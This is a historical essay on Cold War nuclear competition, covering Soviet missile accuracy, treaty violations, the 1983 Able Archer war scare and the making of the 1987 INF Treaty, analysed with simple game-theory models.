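In the late 1970s many American officials feared a "window of vulnerability", several years in which the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. According to a 1981 intelligence estimate, Soviet missiles could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos by aiming two warheads at each, and would be able to destroy about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig compared such estimates with Katayev's data. The table gives the distance from the target within which half the warheads would land.

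| Soviet missiles with MIRV | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First versions, deployed from 1974 | 470 metres, later 400 | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

These differences matter a great deal. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres, and that half of all warheads land within r metres. The chance that one warhead destroys its silo is then:

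1 − 0.5^((300/r)²)

Suppose also that 85 percent of missiles work, as Podvig assumes, and that the attacker sends two warheads from different missiles to each silo. The attack destroys 79 percent of the silos if r is 250 metres, 47 percent if it is 400 and 19 percent if it is 700. In Podvig's own calculation, which uses the actual warheads and numbers of missiles, the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

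Even a successful Soviet attack on American missile silos would have left the United States with its submarines and bombers. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the surviving forces could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy.

Podvig also finds no sign that Moscow was aiming for a first strike. It spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and early warning, and in 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. This is good evidence about priorities in the 1970s but weaker evidence for the next decade, because Moscow approved two missiles with an accuracy of about 220 metres in 1983 and resumed work on guided warheads in 1984. The evidence is also limited because Katayev's papers come from the officials who supervised production, while the General Staff handled the war plans.

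### Why Soviet officials did not feel safe

Many scholars have argued that once both sides can retaliate, further competition is pointless, a view that H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* calls the theory of the nuclear revolution. Podvig's figures support the premise for the United States, which could have retaliated whatever Moscow did, but the Soviet position was weaker. He estimates that in 1979 about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike, some 40 percent fewer than American intelligence thought, and that number fell as American missiles improved.

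A missile that survives an attack is useless if nobody can order its launch. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' science and technology committee, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The missile forces' own institute put the figure at 10 percent. Of the 1,398 land-based missiles the country had in 1980, that would be 28 or 140. Even 28 could have done terrible damage to the United States, but Soviet planners could not be certain of launching that many.

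Green and the political scientist Austin Long found that Soviet leaders took American gains in counterforce seriously and doubted the security of their own deterrent. The two had argued earlier that such doubts were reasonable. According to a review published by ISSF, they concluded that American intelligence had been far better at finding mobile missiles and submarines than most experts believed. If so, the submarines that Jervis associated with his safest world gave Moscow less security than they seemed to. The interviews also support the finding that Soviet leaders were worried. The Soviets estimated that greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

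Some Soviet fears came from faulty reasoning. In tests in the mid-1960s, Soviet engineers found that a ground-level explosion as far as a kilometre away could disable a silo, and they assumed that American scientists knew this too. When satellite photographs showed American silos standing close together under thin covers, the General Staff concluded that Washington did not expect the missiles to survive an attack and so must intend to fire them first. For the next two decades, internal Soviet documents routinely called them first-strike weapons. But the Americans may have worried less about ground bursts, since they relied on explosions in the air and counted a silo as destroyed only if the damage was permanent and visible from space.

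Podvig's findings and those of Green and Long are therefore compatible. Mutual vulnerability was real enough to make Brezhnev dread a nuclear war, but Soviet officials did not trust it to last, so it did not end the competition in weapons. In stag hunt terms, they still thought S was very low.

### Superiority and the design bureaus

Fear does not explain everything Moscow built. Former officials told Hines that the Soviet Union sought superiority after reaching parity in the early 1970s, and one said that it officially adopted parity as its aim only after 1985. They thought new technology could upset parity at any time, so they would feel safe only with a clear lead. This is Jervis's "deep" security dilemma, in which a government prefers arming alone (T) to mutual restraint (R) even if it has no wish to conquer anyone.

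Podvig disagrees and finds no effort to go beyond rough equality. Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based missiles by the early 1980s and no increase after that, while American intelligence expected about 10,000 by 1988. The two accounts may differ mainly in what they measure. The planned total was almost three times the number on American land-based missiles in the mid-1970s, but the United States had more strategic warheads overall. Moscow could have been seeking a large lead in one category to offset weakness in others.

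Podvig and Hines agree that the arms industry strongly influenced how many weapons the Soviet Union built. In July 1969 the Defence Council, the main body for military decisions, met to choose between two new missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the council to build forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. The council then ordered both missiles. Podvig thinks officials chose the types largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. At one point under Brezhnev, the Soviet Union was developing twelve types of intercontinental missile.

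The arms industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested, according to Burr and Savranskaya, and its officials resisted cuts because the cuts would cause unemployment. When Dmitri Ustinov, who had long overseen arms production, became defence minister in 1976, General Makhmut Gareev thought the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy". Retired generals have reason to blame the manufacturers, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not fully convinced. But officials from the industry told Hines much the same thing.

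American programmes influenced the kinds of weapons Moscow developed more than how many it built. Soviet designers copied MIRV, and they built the Buran space shuttle, despite the defence ministry's objections, because they mistook the American shuttle for a military system. Argument could also change Soviet policy. Georgy Kornienko, a former first deputy foreign minister, gave Keldysh almost sole credit for stopping plans to compete with the United States in large-scale missile defence. If he was right, both persuasion and fear of losing the race contributed to Moscow's change of mind after Glassboro.

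### Two secret violations

The two best-known Soviet treaty violations are evidence of whether Moscow would cheat when it had the chance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

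The United States had stopped, but many of the people involved did not believe it, so this may not have been a plain choice of T over R. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were hiding a programme until he visited their former sites in 1991. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has argued that a double-agent operation fed Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work. Officials who believed such reports thought they were choosing between P and S, and even a government with stag hunt preferences would then have armed.

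The evidence for this motive comes mostly from recollections, and the belief that the Americans were cheating was convenient for people who were breaking a treaty themselves. A government that only feared American cheating could have pressed for inspections, which would have exposed it. A secret weapon also could not deter an attack. The programme therefore remains the strongest Soviet evidence for the prisoner's dilemma, though its weapons were much easier to hide than missiles.

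The Soviet Union also violated the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required new early warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, so that they could not guide a national missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres inside the country and pointed across Soviet territory. American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was finished. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft, and said that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation.

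Savel'yev and Detinov attribute the choice of site to cost. The radar was meant to close a gap in the warning system to the north-east, and building it in the far north, where it would have been legal, would have cost much more. Officials knew that the site conflicted with the treaty. By this account, they wanted better warning, which would mainly have helped them to retaliate, and were not secretly preparing a missile defence. But they were willing to break an agreement to save money, even though nobody could hide a building of that size from satellites. The theory of repeated games does not explain this well unless they expected their cover story to work or the penalty to be small.

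### Leaders, generals and industrialists

A single Soviet ranking of the outcomes would hide differences among the decision-makers. Brezhnev feared nuclear war and supported arms control, so he probably preferred mutual restraint to an unlimited race, which would rule out deadlock for him. The evidence does not show whether he would have given up a lead he could have kept. The germ weapons programme suggests that the leadership as a whole would not always have given one up.

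Grechko generally opposed arms control and resisted spending on stronger silos because he wanted the money for more missiles. His preferences look like deadlock. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, cared more about modern technology than about numbers and clashed with Ustinov over it. Officers like Ogarkov wanted a lead because they thought equality was unsafe. They therefore had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, for the reasons a spiral theorist would expect. The misreading of American silos also supports the spiral model, although the desire for superiority means that some American suspicion was justified.

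The Soviet missile industry had deadlock preferences. It wanted to keep building whatever the Americans did, because even a limit that both sides kept would have closed production lines. Its influence grew as Brezhnev's health failed in the mid-1970s. Hines concludes that the Soviet Union would probably have kept building even if the United States had cut back its programmes. If so, unilateral restraint of the kind Osgood recommended had little chance of reducing Soviet numbers in those years. A treaty could do more, because it gave political leaders a reason to overrule the designers. Before SALT II, for example, Soviet officials considered a version of one missile with 38 warheads and a version of another with 18. The treaty ruled them out, though Podvig thinks they may have been too impractical to build anyway.

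## Was the 1983 war scare a spiral towards war?

In November 1983, NATO staff officers rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Some officials and historians have concluded that Moscow suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and that some Soviet forces prepared to strike first. If they are right, this was the danger Schelling had described, in which each side might attack only because it expected the other to. Others think Soviet leaders barely noticed the exercise.

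### The exercise

Able Archer took place every year at the end of Autumn Forge, a longer series of manoeuvres with real troops. In the 1983 script, as summarised by the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes against cities in Eastern Europe. When those failed to stop the advance, it launched an all-out attack.

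A British intelligence report of March 1984, reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025), describes what was new in the 1983 exercise. NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to subordinate commands. Earlier exercises were scripted to start with NATO forces at General Alert. In 1983 the forces started at normal readiness, and a series of messages moved them on paper through each stage of alert. Anyone listening would have heard something closer to the start of a real mobilisation.

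According to Miles, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise so that Moscow could see it was only a rehearsal.

### Project RYaN

Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a mobilisation. Project RYaN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", was an attempt by the KGB, the Soviet security service, and its East European partners to detect a Western strike in advance. Yuri Andropov started it as head of the KGB, before he became Soviet leader in November 1982. He told officers in a March 1981 speech that they must not miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech from Ukrainian files. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its stations in the West a list of things to watch, including blood bank stocks and plans for evacuating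 government leaders. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

RYaN was also a computing project, and accounts of that part conflict. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a computer model that used 40,000 weighted items to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered 60 percent safe and 40 percent the critical threshold, and by 1984 the figure was 45 percent. The board thought the model had been running since 1979 and that its results went to the Politburo every month.

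Miles, using East German files, found a research project that was far from ready. In 1983 the intelligence services were still arguing over which indicators to include, and they did not settle on the final list of 292 until 1986. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterparts that the central decisions had yet to be made. But in talks with them that October he also said that some officers abroad were already sending in reports every two weeks. The computer could not yet be used to decide whether to launch missiles, but the older method of asking spies what they had seen was in full use.

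According to the board, none of the KGB political officers in London who worked on RYaN believed an attack was close, but the station sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow demanded them. Two officers complained that their own station was partly to blame for Moscow's mistake. Headquarters could read such reports as confirmation and ask for more. This was a kind of spiral, but it ran between Moscow and its own officers and could continue without any new American move.

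### From the airliner to the alert

| Date in 1983 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner that has strayed into Soviet airspace, with 269 people on board |
| 26 September | A Soviet satellite system reports a mass launch of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismisses it as a false alarm |
| 22 October | Reagan decides to invade Grenada, where a communist-led coup has killed the prime minister |
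| 2 November | Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany go on heightened alert |
| 2–11 November | NATO holds Able Archer 83 |
| 19 November | The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, warns about NATO exercises in the newspaper *Pravda* |

NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Andropov thought could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

American intelligence dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda in two formal estimates in 1984. The opposing view came mainly from two men. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow feared a surprise attack. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, circulated a memorandum about the Soviet alert as he retired in January 1989. His memorandum led the advisory board to investigate. The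 board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and concluded that the United States might have placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

The State Department printed the Perroots memorandum in its official history of American foreign policy in 2021. It removed the memorandum and the rest of a 15-page appendix after an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the CIA could withhold the original. The National Security Archive republished the pages in November 2025. The release mostly restored evidence that historians had already seen, but it included one new document, a CIA study of how Warsaw Pact officers expected a nuclear war to begin. The study found a strong Soviet bias towards striking first, but left open how far the war scare reflected real fear.

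Miles thinks the near miss is a myth. He argues that claims that war was close rest directly or indirectly on Gordievsky, or on American officials' guesses about what Soviet officials believed, and that the files of the Warsaw Pact governments contradict these claims. The two sides of this debate often argue about different questions, because Soviet leaders could have been afraid without moving their forces, or moved them without considering using them.

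### Was the fear real?

Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". The point appeared again in a confidential General Staff journal in February 1984. Vitaly Katayev recalled that his department treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

Neither published statement is conclusive. Ustinov wrote shortly before the new American missiles were due to arrive, and he used the danger to argue for better-prepared forces. The journal article attributed its judgement to Western observers, but the National Security Archive suspects that this disguised the author's own opinion.

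Andropov's private remarks leave it unclear whether he expected an American attack. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought Washington wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. Miles treats this as evidence that Andropov did not expect an attack, but leaves out the next sentence in the record, "Maybe I am wrong." Both camps also cite the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Dobrynin wrote that Soviet policymakers never expected a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, but named Andropov as the probable exception.

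Many Soviet officers later denied that there had been a war scare. General Andrian Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but no belief in an immediate threat. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then the second-ranking officer on the General Staff, called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications" and could not remember Able Archer. The name may be part of the reason, since Soviet officers generally knew the whole series of exercises as Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev told another interviewer that Autumn Forge was among the most dangerous NATO exercises, and that in 1983 he had thought the United States might start a war.

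The testimony is much stronger evidence of a general fear of American intentions than of a belief that this exercise concealed an attack. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, drew a similar distinction in a January 1984 memorandum quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). He judged that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an imminent clash but were very nervous about the next five to ten years, when the military balance might shift decisively against them.

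### Which forces moved?

The evidence is strongest for the military alert, and most of it does not come from Gordievsky. General Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, twice pointed out that Gordievsky had known nothing about the alert. Perroots relied on intercepted communications, and on 5 November he read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in every regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. American analysts inferred that the crews were loading real weapons in a combination they had never carried before.

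A second report, dated 2 December, was more alarming. The commander of the Soviet air force had also put the 4th Air Army in Poland on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The advisory board added that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. It also found that Soviet air units had suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

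The alert was limited. The CIA replied to Perroots that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted the same posture, and the board acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations for war. General Viktor Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the rocket forces, recalled that his missiles went on combat alert but never came close to launching. An officer in the missile forces told an interviewer that the crews' superiors had attributed the higher alert to the national holiday on 7 November, when they thought an attack was more likely, and had not mentioned the exercise.

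Miles sees the alert as a normal response to a big exercise, partly meant to remind Washington that Soviet forces were ready. The secrecy counts against the idea that it was a reminder, because a show of readiness works only if the other side can see it. According to the board, Soviet commanders gave many of the orders in ways meant to escape American detection. Perroots wrote that the suspension of flights had lasted about a week before an American warning indicator changed.

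Miles also argues that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise's script moved to nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. But elsewhere in the article he dates the nuclear part of the exercise from 7 November, and by the board's dates the flight suspension lasted until the 10th, which weakens his argument. The State Department's historians found that the Soviet military had "unquestionably" reacted differently from previous years, but they considered its motives unclear.

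### Did leaders come near a decision to strike?

Miles has much better evidence on this question. East German officers knew the script in advance, and their briefing explained that the nuclear phase reflected the exercise's aims rather than NATO's view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak military's account of Able Archer was barely over a page long. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. Soviet officers also monitored an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

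The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but when it met on 15 November, just after the exercise, it discussed only domestic business. The National Security Archive objects that Andropov was seriously ill and governed from his hospital bed, so the important conversations may have left no record. Miles replies that Andropov's guards remembered no emergency visits, and that Mikhail Gorbachev, who was close to Andropov, said the matter had never reached him. The Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

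A simple calculation shows why real fear need not lead to a first strike. Suppose a Soviet leader puts his loss at 100 if he is struck first, 90 if he strikes first and the Americans retaliate, and zero if he waits and no attack comes. If he thinks the probability of an American attack is f, his expected loss from waiting is 100f, so he should strike only if f is above 90 percent. If a first strike would destroy enough American weapons to reduce his loss from striking to 50, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A leader who thought there was a 5 percent chance of attack would have good reason to arm aircraft and disperse missiles, but not to strike first.

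Armed aircraft and dispersed missiles look like preparations for an attack. The board recognised that Soviet forces might have been getting ready to strike first, or might only have wanted to be able to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. Perroots had to respond without knowing which. When his commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the alert level of real American forces, Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was insufficient. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known about the 4th Air Army.

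If Minter had raised the alert, Soviet officers would have seen real preparations on top of simulated ones. Gordievsky reported that analysts in Moscow expected an attack to begin from an alert stage called State Orange, which American forces were simulating when Minter asked his question. A spiral towards war needs each side to respond to the other, and in November 1983 the Americans did not respond. No one knows how far it would have gone if they had, and Perroots himself doubted whether war had ever been possible.

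### What the episode can test

In *Article Review 1024*, Joseph Torigian (2021) largely accepts Miles's account but asks whether Able Archer was a good test of nuclear stability. If Soviet observers recognised a familiar exercise, their calm is weak evidence of how they would have behaved after a real shock. Torigian suggests that the false alarm of 26 September may be better evidence. Satellites had reported a launch, and the General Staff still accepted Petrov's judgement immediately. This suggests that senior officers thought an attack out of the blue very unlikely, though it may also mean that they distrusted a new warning system.

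Both events concern the decision to use weapons and provide little evidence about the decision to build them. A government that wanted superiority would fear a surprise attack as much as one that wanted equal limits, so we cannot infer from the alert whether Moscow had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. Andropov's remark about checkmate is more relevant to the decision to build, because it describes a fear that American superiority would let Washington dictate terms. That fear would be a reason to keep up in the arms race even if nobody expected a war.

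The episode also only partly fits the spiral model, in which each side frightens the other without meaning to. Able Archer fits, since American officers considered it routine and found it hard to believe that anyone could see it as a threat. But other American actions were meant to frighten, and Moscow did not misread them. In the spring of 1983, navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific. An internal history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, says such operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

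### Reagan's diary

The most damaging step in the spiral is assuming that the other side knows one's intentions are peaceful. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan questioned that assumption in his diary. He wrote that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack them. In his memoirs he recalled beginning to realise that many Soviet officials thought the United States might strike first.

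Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave a different account in a conversation that the CIA recorded in 1988. He said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that should not bother Washington, or pretending to be afraid in order to intimidate. He also said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. The diary is better evidence of what Reagan believed at the time, but it does not refute McFarlane's account of the plan. It also does not show that Able Archer changed Reagan's mind, because the entry does not mention the exercise and was written two weeks before the report on the 4th Air Army.

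Reagan did not need to be sure that the fear was real to take it seriously. The advisory board criticised the 1984 estimates for choosing the most likely explanation without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Suppose that taking a feigned fear seriously does 1 unit of harm, perhaps the inconvenience of changing an exercise, and that dismissing a real one does 99. Taking the fear seriously is then the better policy whenever the chance that it is real exceeds 1 percent.

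Torigian argues that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped lead him to seek steadier relations with Moscow. If so, his belief mattered even if the scare was largely imaginary. But Reagan still did not find the Soviets' fear reasonable. In the same entry he asked what they had that anyone would want.

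## How did the INF Treaty become possible?

On 23 November 1983, five days after Reagan wrote that diary entry, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) because new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. Four years later the two governments agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind. The Soviet Union had rejected a very similar deal in 1981, so any explanation of the treaty also has to account for the six-year delay.

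### The missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It could reach all of Western Europe but not the American mainland. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites Katayev's recollection that the defence minister and a few party secretaries made the decision under a lot of pressure from missile designers and without expert advice.

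NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding both to deploy American missiles and to offer negotiations. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, NATO deployed or planned 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles across five countries. The Pershing II alarmed Moscow most. Andropov feared its six-minute flight time, whereas a cruise missile, flying at roughly the speed of an airliner, would need about three hours to cover 2,500 kilometres. Gorbachev later called the Pershings "a gun pressed to our temple", although American specialists doubted that the missiles had the range or accuracy to wipe out the Soviet leadership.

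According to Brookings (2016), NATO wanted the missiles either to negotiate Soviet numbers down or, if talks failed, to fill a perceived gap in its options for nuclear escalation. Officials who wanted leverage would trade the missiles away for a good treaty, but those who worried about the gap might prefer to keep them.

Reagan proposed the zero option in November 1981. It would have required Moscow to scrap hundreds of missiles already in service, while Washington would only have cancelled missiles it had not yet deployed. The Soviet government refused, and wanted British and French missiles to count in any agreement. Large protests in Western Europe also gave it some hope that the American missiles would never arrive. It left the talks when the missiles did arrive. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, it agreed to new talks on INF, strategic weapons and space, which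 opened that March.

### From the test moratorium to Reykjavik

Gorbachev's first initiative, on 30 July 1985, was to stop nuclear testing and invite the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused. It argued that Moscow had stopped only after finishing a new generation of warheads, and that nobody could verify a halt.

The physicist Frank von Hippel worked with Soviet scientists at the time and later described how they answered the second objection (von Hippel 2013). In July 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Many Politburo members disliked the idea. When Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, his adviser Evgeny Velikhov told him that the Americans were already there.

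In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in three stages, starting with halving strategic forces and removing INF from Europe. The General Staff had written the plan expecting Washington to refuse. Marshal Akhromeyev, by then chief of the General Staff, reasoned that if Washington accepted, the Soviet Union could exploit its advantage in conventional forces. Savranskaya and Blanton compare this with the thinking behind the zero option. In both cases the leader took the idea more seriously than its drafters did. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Gorbachev's spokesman later said Gorbachev had used the plan to trap his own generals into supporting deep cuts.

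When Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he stopped insisting on counting British and French weapons and accepted the removal of INF from Europe. But he offered this only as part of a package that included limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's 1983 plan to defend against missiles. Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep work on space defences inside the laboratory. Reagan rejected those limits, and the summit ended without an agreement.

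### Dropping the package

On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memorandum urging him to negotiate INF separately (National Security Archive, *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*, 2019). The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

In April Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that the treaty could also cover shorter-range missiles, including the new SS-23, or Oka, whose tested range of 400 kilometres was below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze invited Akhromeyev to the meeting only after they had made this concession. Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the incident to replace Sokolov.

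Katayev's papers make the concession look less one-sided. They show that a modified Oka had a real range of up to 600 kilometres and that officials recommended keeping this from the Americans. Shultz therefore had a stronger case for including the missile than he could prove, and Soviet openness was still limited in 1987.

Some American officials also resisted. The Pentagon suggested converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles for West Germany, and Weinberger wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with conventional warheads. One would expect officials with deadlock preferences to raise new objections to terms that Washington itself had proposed. Reagan overruled Weinberger. In July Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles in Asia as well, and in August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised to scrap his country's Pershing IAs. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty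 on 8 December 1987.

### What the treaty required

By 1991 the two sides had destroyed these missiles:

| Range | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889 | 677 |
| 500 to 1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union gave up 2.2 missiles for each American one. The gap in warheads was wider because the Soviet missiles included 654 SS-20s, by the count in Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019), and each SS-20 could carry three warheads. If every other missile carried one, the Soviet missiles could have delivered 3,154 warheads and the American ones 846. The treaty did not require either side to dismantle the warheads.

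In 1963 the two governments had failed to agree whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The INF Treaty let American inspectors check the declared numbers at 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet inspectors do the same at 31 American ones. Inspectors from both countries also watched the missiles being destroyed. Each country could station up to 30 people outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. Over the same period, each could make 185 short-notice visits to former missile sites, falling from 20 a year to 10. The Federation of American Scientists counted 749 American inspections and 554 Soviet or Russian ones by June 1994.

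Moscow had been willing to let inspectors visit any place at any time, but Washington refused because it had its own secrets to protect. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspectors can see too much. The treaty could work with less access because it banned these missiles completely, so finding even one anywhere would prove a violation. A few hidden missiles would also have given a cheater little advantage, since both countries still had thousands of strategic warheads.

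### Did NATO's missiles bring Moscow round?

Supporters of the 1979 decision argue that Moscow gave up its missiles because NATO had deployed missiles to trade for them. This explanation doesn't require any change in Soviet preferences. Let w be the probability, in Soviet eyes, that European protest would stop the deployment. By refusing the zero option, Moscow would get T with probability w, because it would keep its missiles and face no new ones. Otherwise it would get P. Refusing was the better choice if:

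w > (R − P)/(T − P)

Assume that Moscow valued keeping its missiles while NATO deployed none at 4, neither side having them at 3, and both sides having them at 2. It should then have refused a ban on both sides' missiles if it thought Western protest had more than an even chance of stopping NATO's deployment. Once NATO's missiles were in place, that chance was close to zero, so Moscow should have accepted the ban even though its payoffs were the same.

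Savranskaya and Blanton find that Soviet commanders backed the treaty because it removed the American missiles they feared most, which supports this account. But by this reasoning, Moscow should have changed its position in 1984. Instead, it prepared for a long confrontation, and Dobrynin thought that Reagan's belligerence had the opposite effect to the one Washington intended. Moscow may have been holding out for better terms, as in Fearon's bargaining model, but it eventually accepted worse ones.

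Leverage is also a poor explanation for the shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 957 of them, while the United States had none deployed. Shultz insisted on the right to match any that Moscow kept, but a threat to build missiles had not been enough to get Moscow to accept the zero option in 1981.

### Concessions as signals

Kydd explains the concessions as reassurance, meaning steps that a state intent on exploiting others would not take. His article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) applies this idea to Gorbachev, and his later book treats the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal that Moscow wanted only security. The unequal cuts and the inspections are both consistent with this explanation.

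However, an aggressive Soviet Union might also have wanted this treaty. Soviet war plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that armies could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield. Fewer nuclear weapons in Europe would have made a conventional offensive more practical. Akhromeyev had seen this advantage in abolishing nuclear weapons, and Henry Kissinger objected to abolition for the same reason when he visited Moscow in February 1987. Gorbachev's offer to cut conventional forces in Europe by 25 percent was therefore better evidence of peaceful aims than the missile cuts alone, although an offer is weaker evidence than a completed reduction.

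Other political scientists think that Soviet domestic reforms did more to build trust. In December 1986, for example, Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. A government can take such a step even if it deeply mistrusts its rival, because the rival can do little to exploit it. In *Trust or verification*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue that the leaders must have trusted each other to some extent before they let inspectors in, because doing so made them vulnerable.

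Signalling explains the warmer relations after 1987 better than it explains the treaty. Washington had proposed the zero option when it trusted Moscow very little, so it didn't need much reassurance to sign. Kydd's account also starts with a Soviet government that already wanted to reassure the United States. Explaining why Moscow refused the zero option in 1981 requires the further assumption that Brezhnev's government either didn't want to reassure Washington or saw no need to.

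### New leaders and their advisers

A third explanation is that Gorbachev ranked the outcomes differently from his predecessors. He considered the arms race dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy. In January 1986 his future aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev had recognised there was no real risk in disarming, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". A leader who believes this sees much less danger in S and little use for T, so he has stag hunt preferences and needs little trust to show restraint.

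The Politburo records support this reading. In April 1987 Gorbachev complained to colleagues that Shultz only wanted to extract concessions, but still insisted that a treaty would serve Soviet interests. In July he defended the unequal cuts as a way to clear Europe of nuclear weapons. He made these arguments in private, so he was not trying to impress the West.

Economic strain alone is a less convincing explanation for the treaty. The Soviet Union had already paid for its SS-20s, and destroying the Oka missiles was expensive. Any large savings would have to come from later agreements on strategic and conventional forces. The Soviet economy had also been in difficulty under Brezhnev, but he had not concluded that it called for such a treaty.

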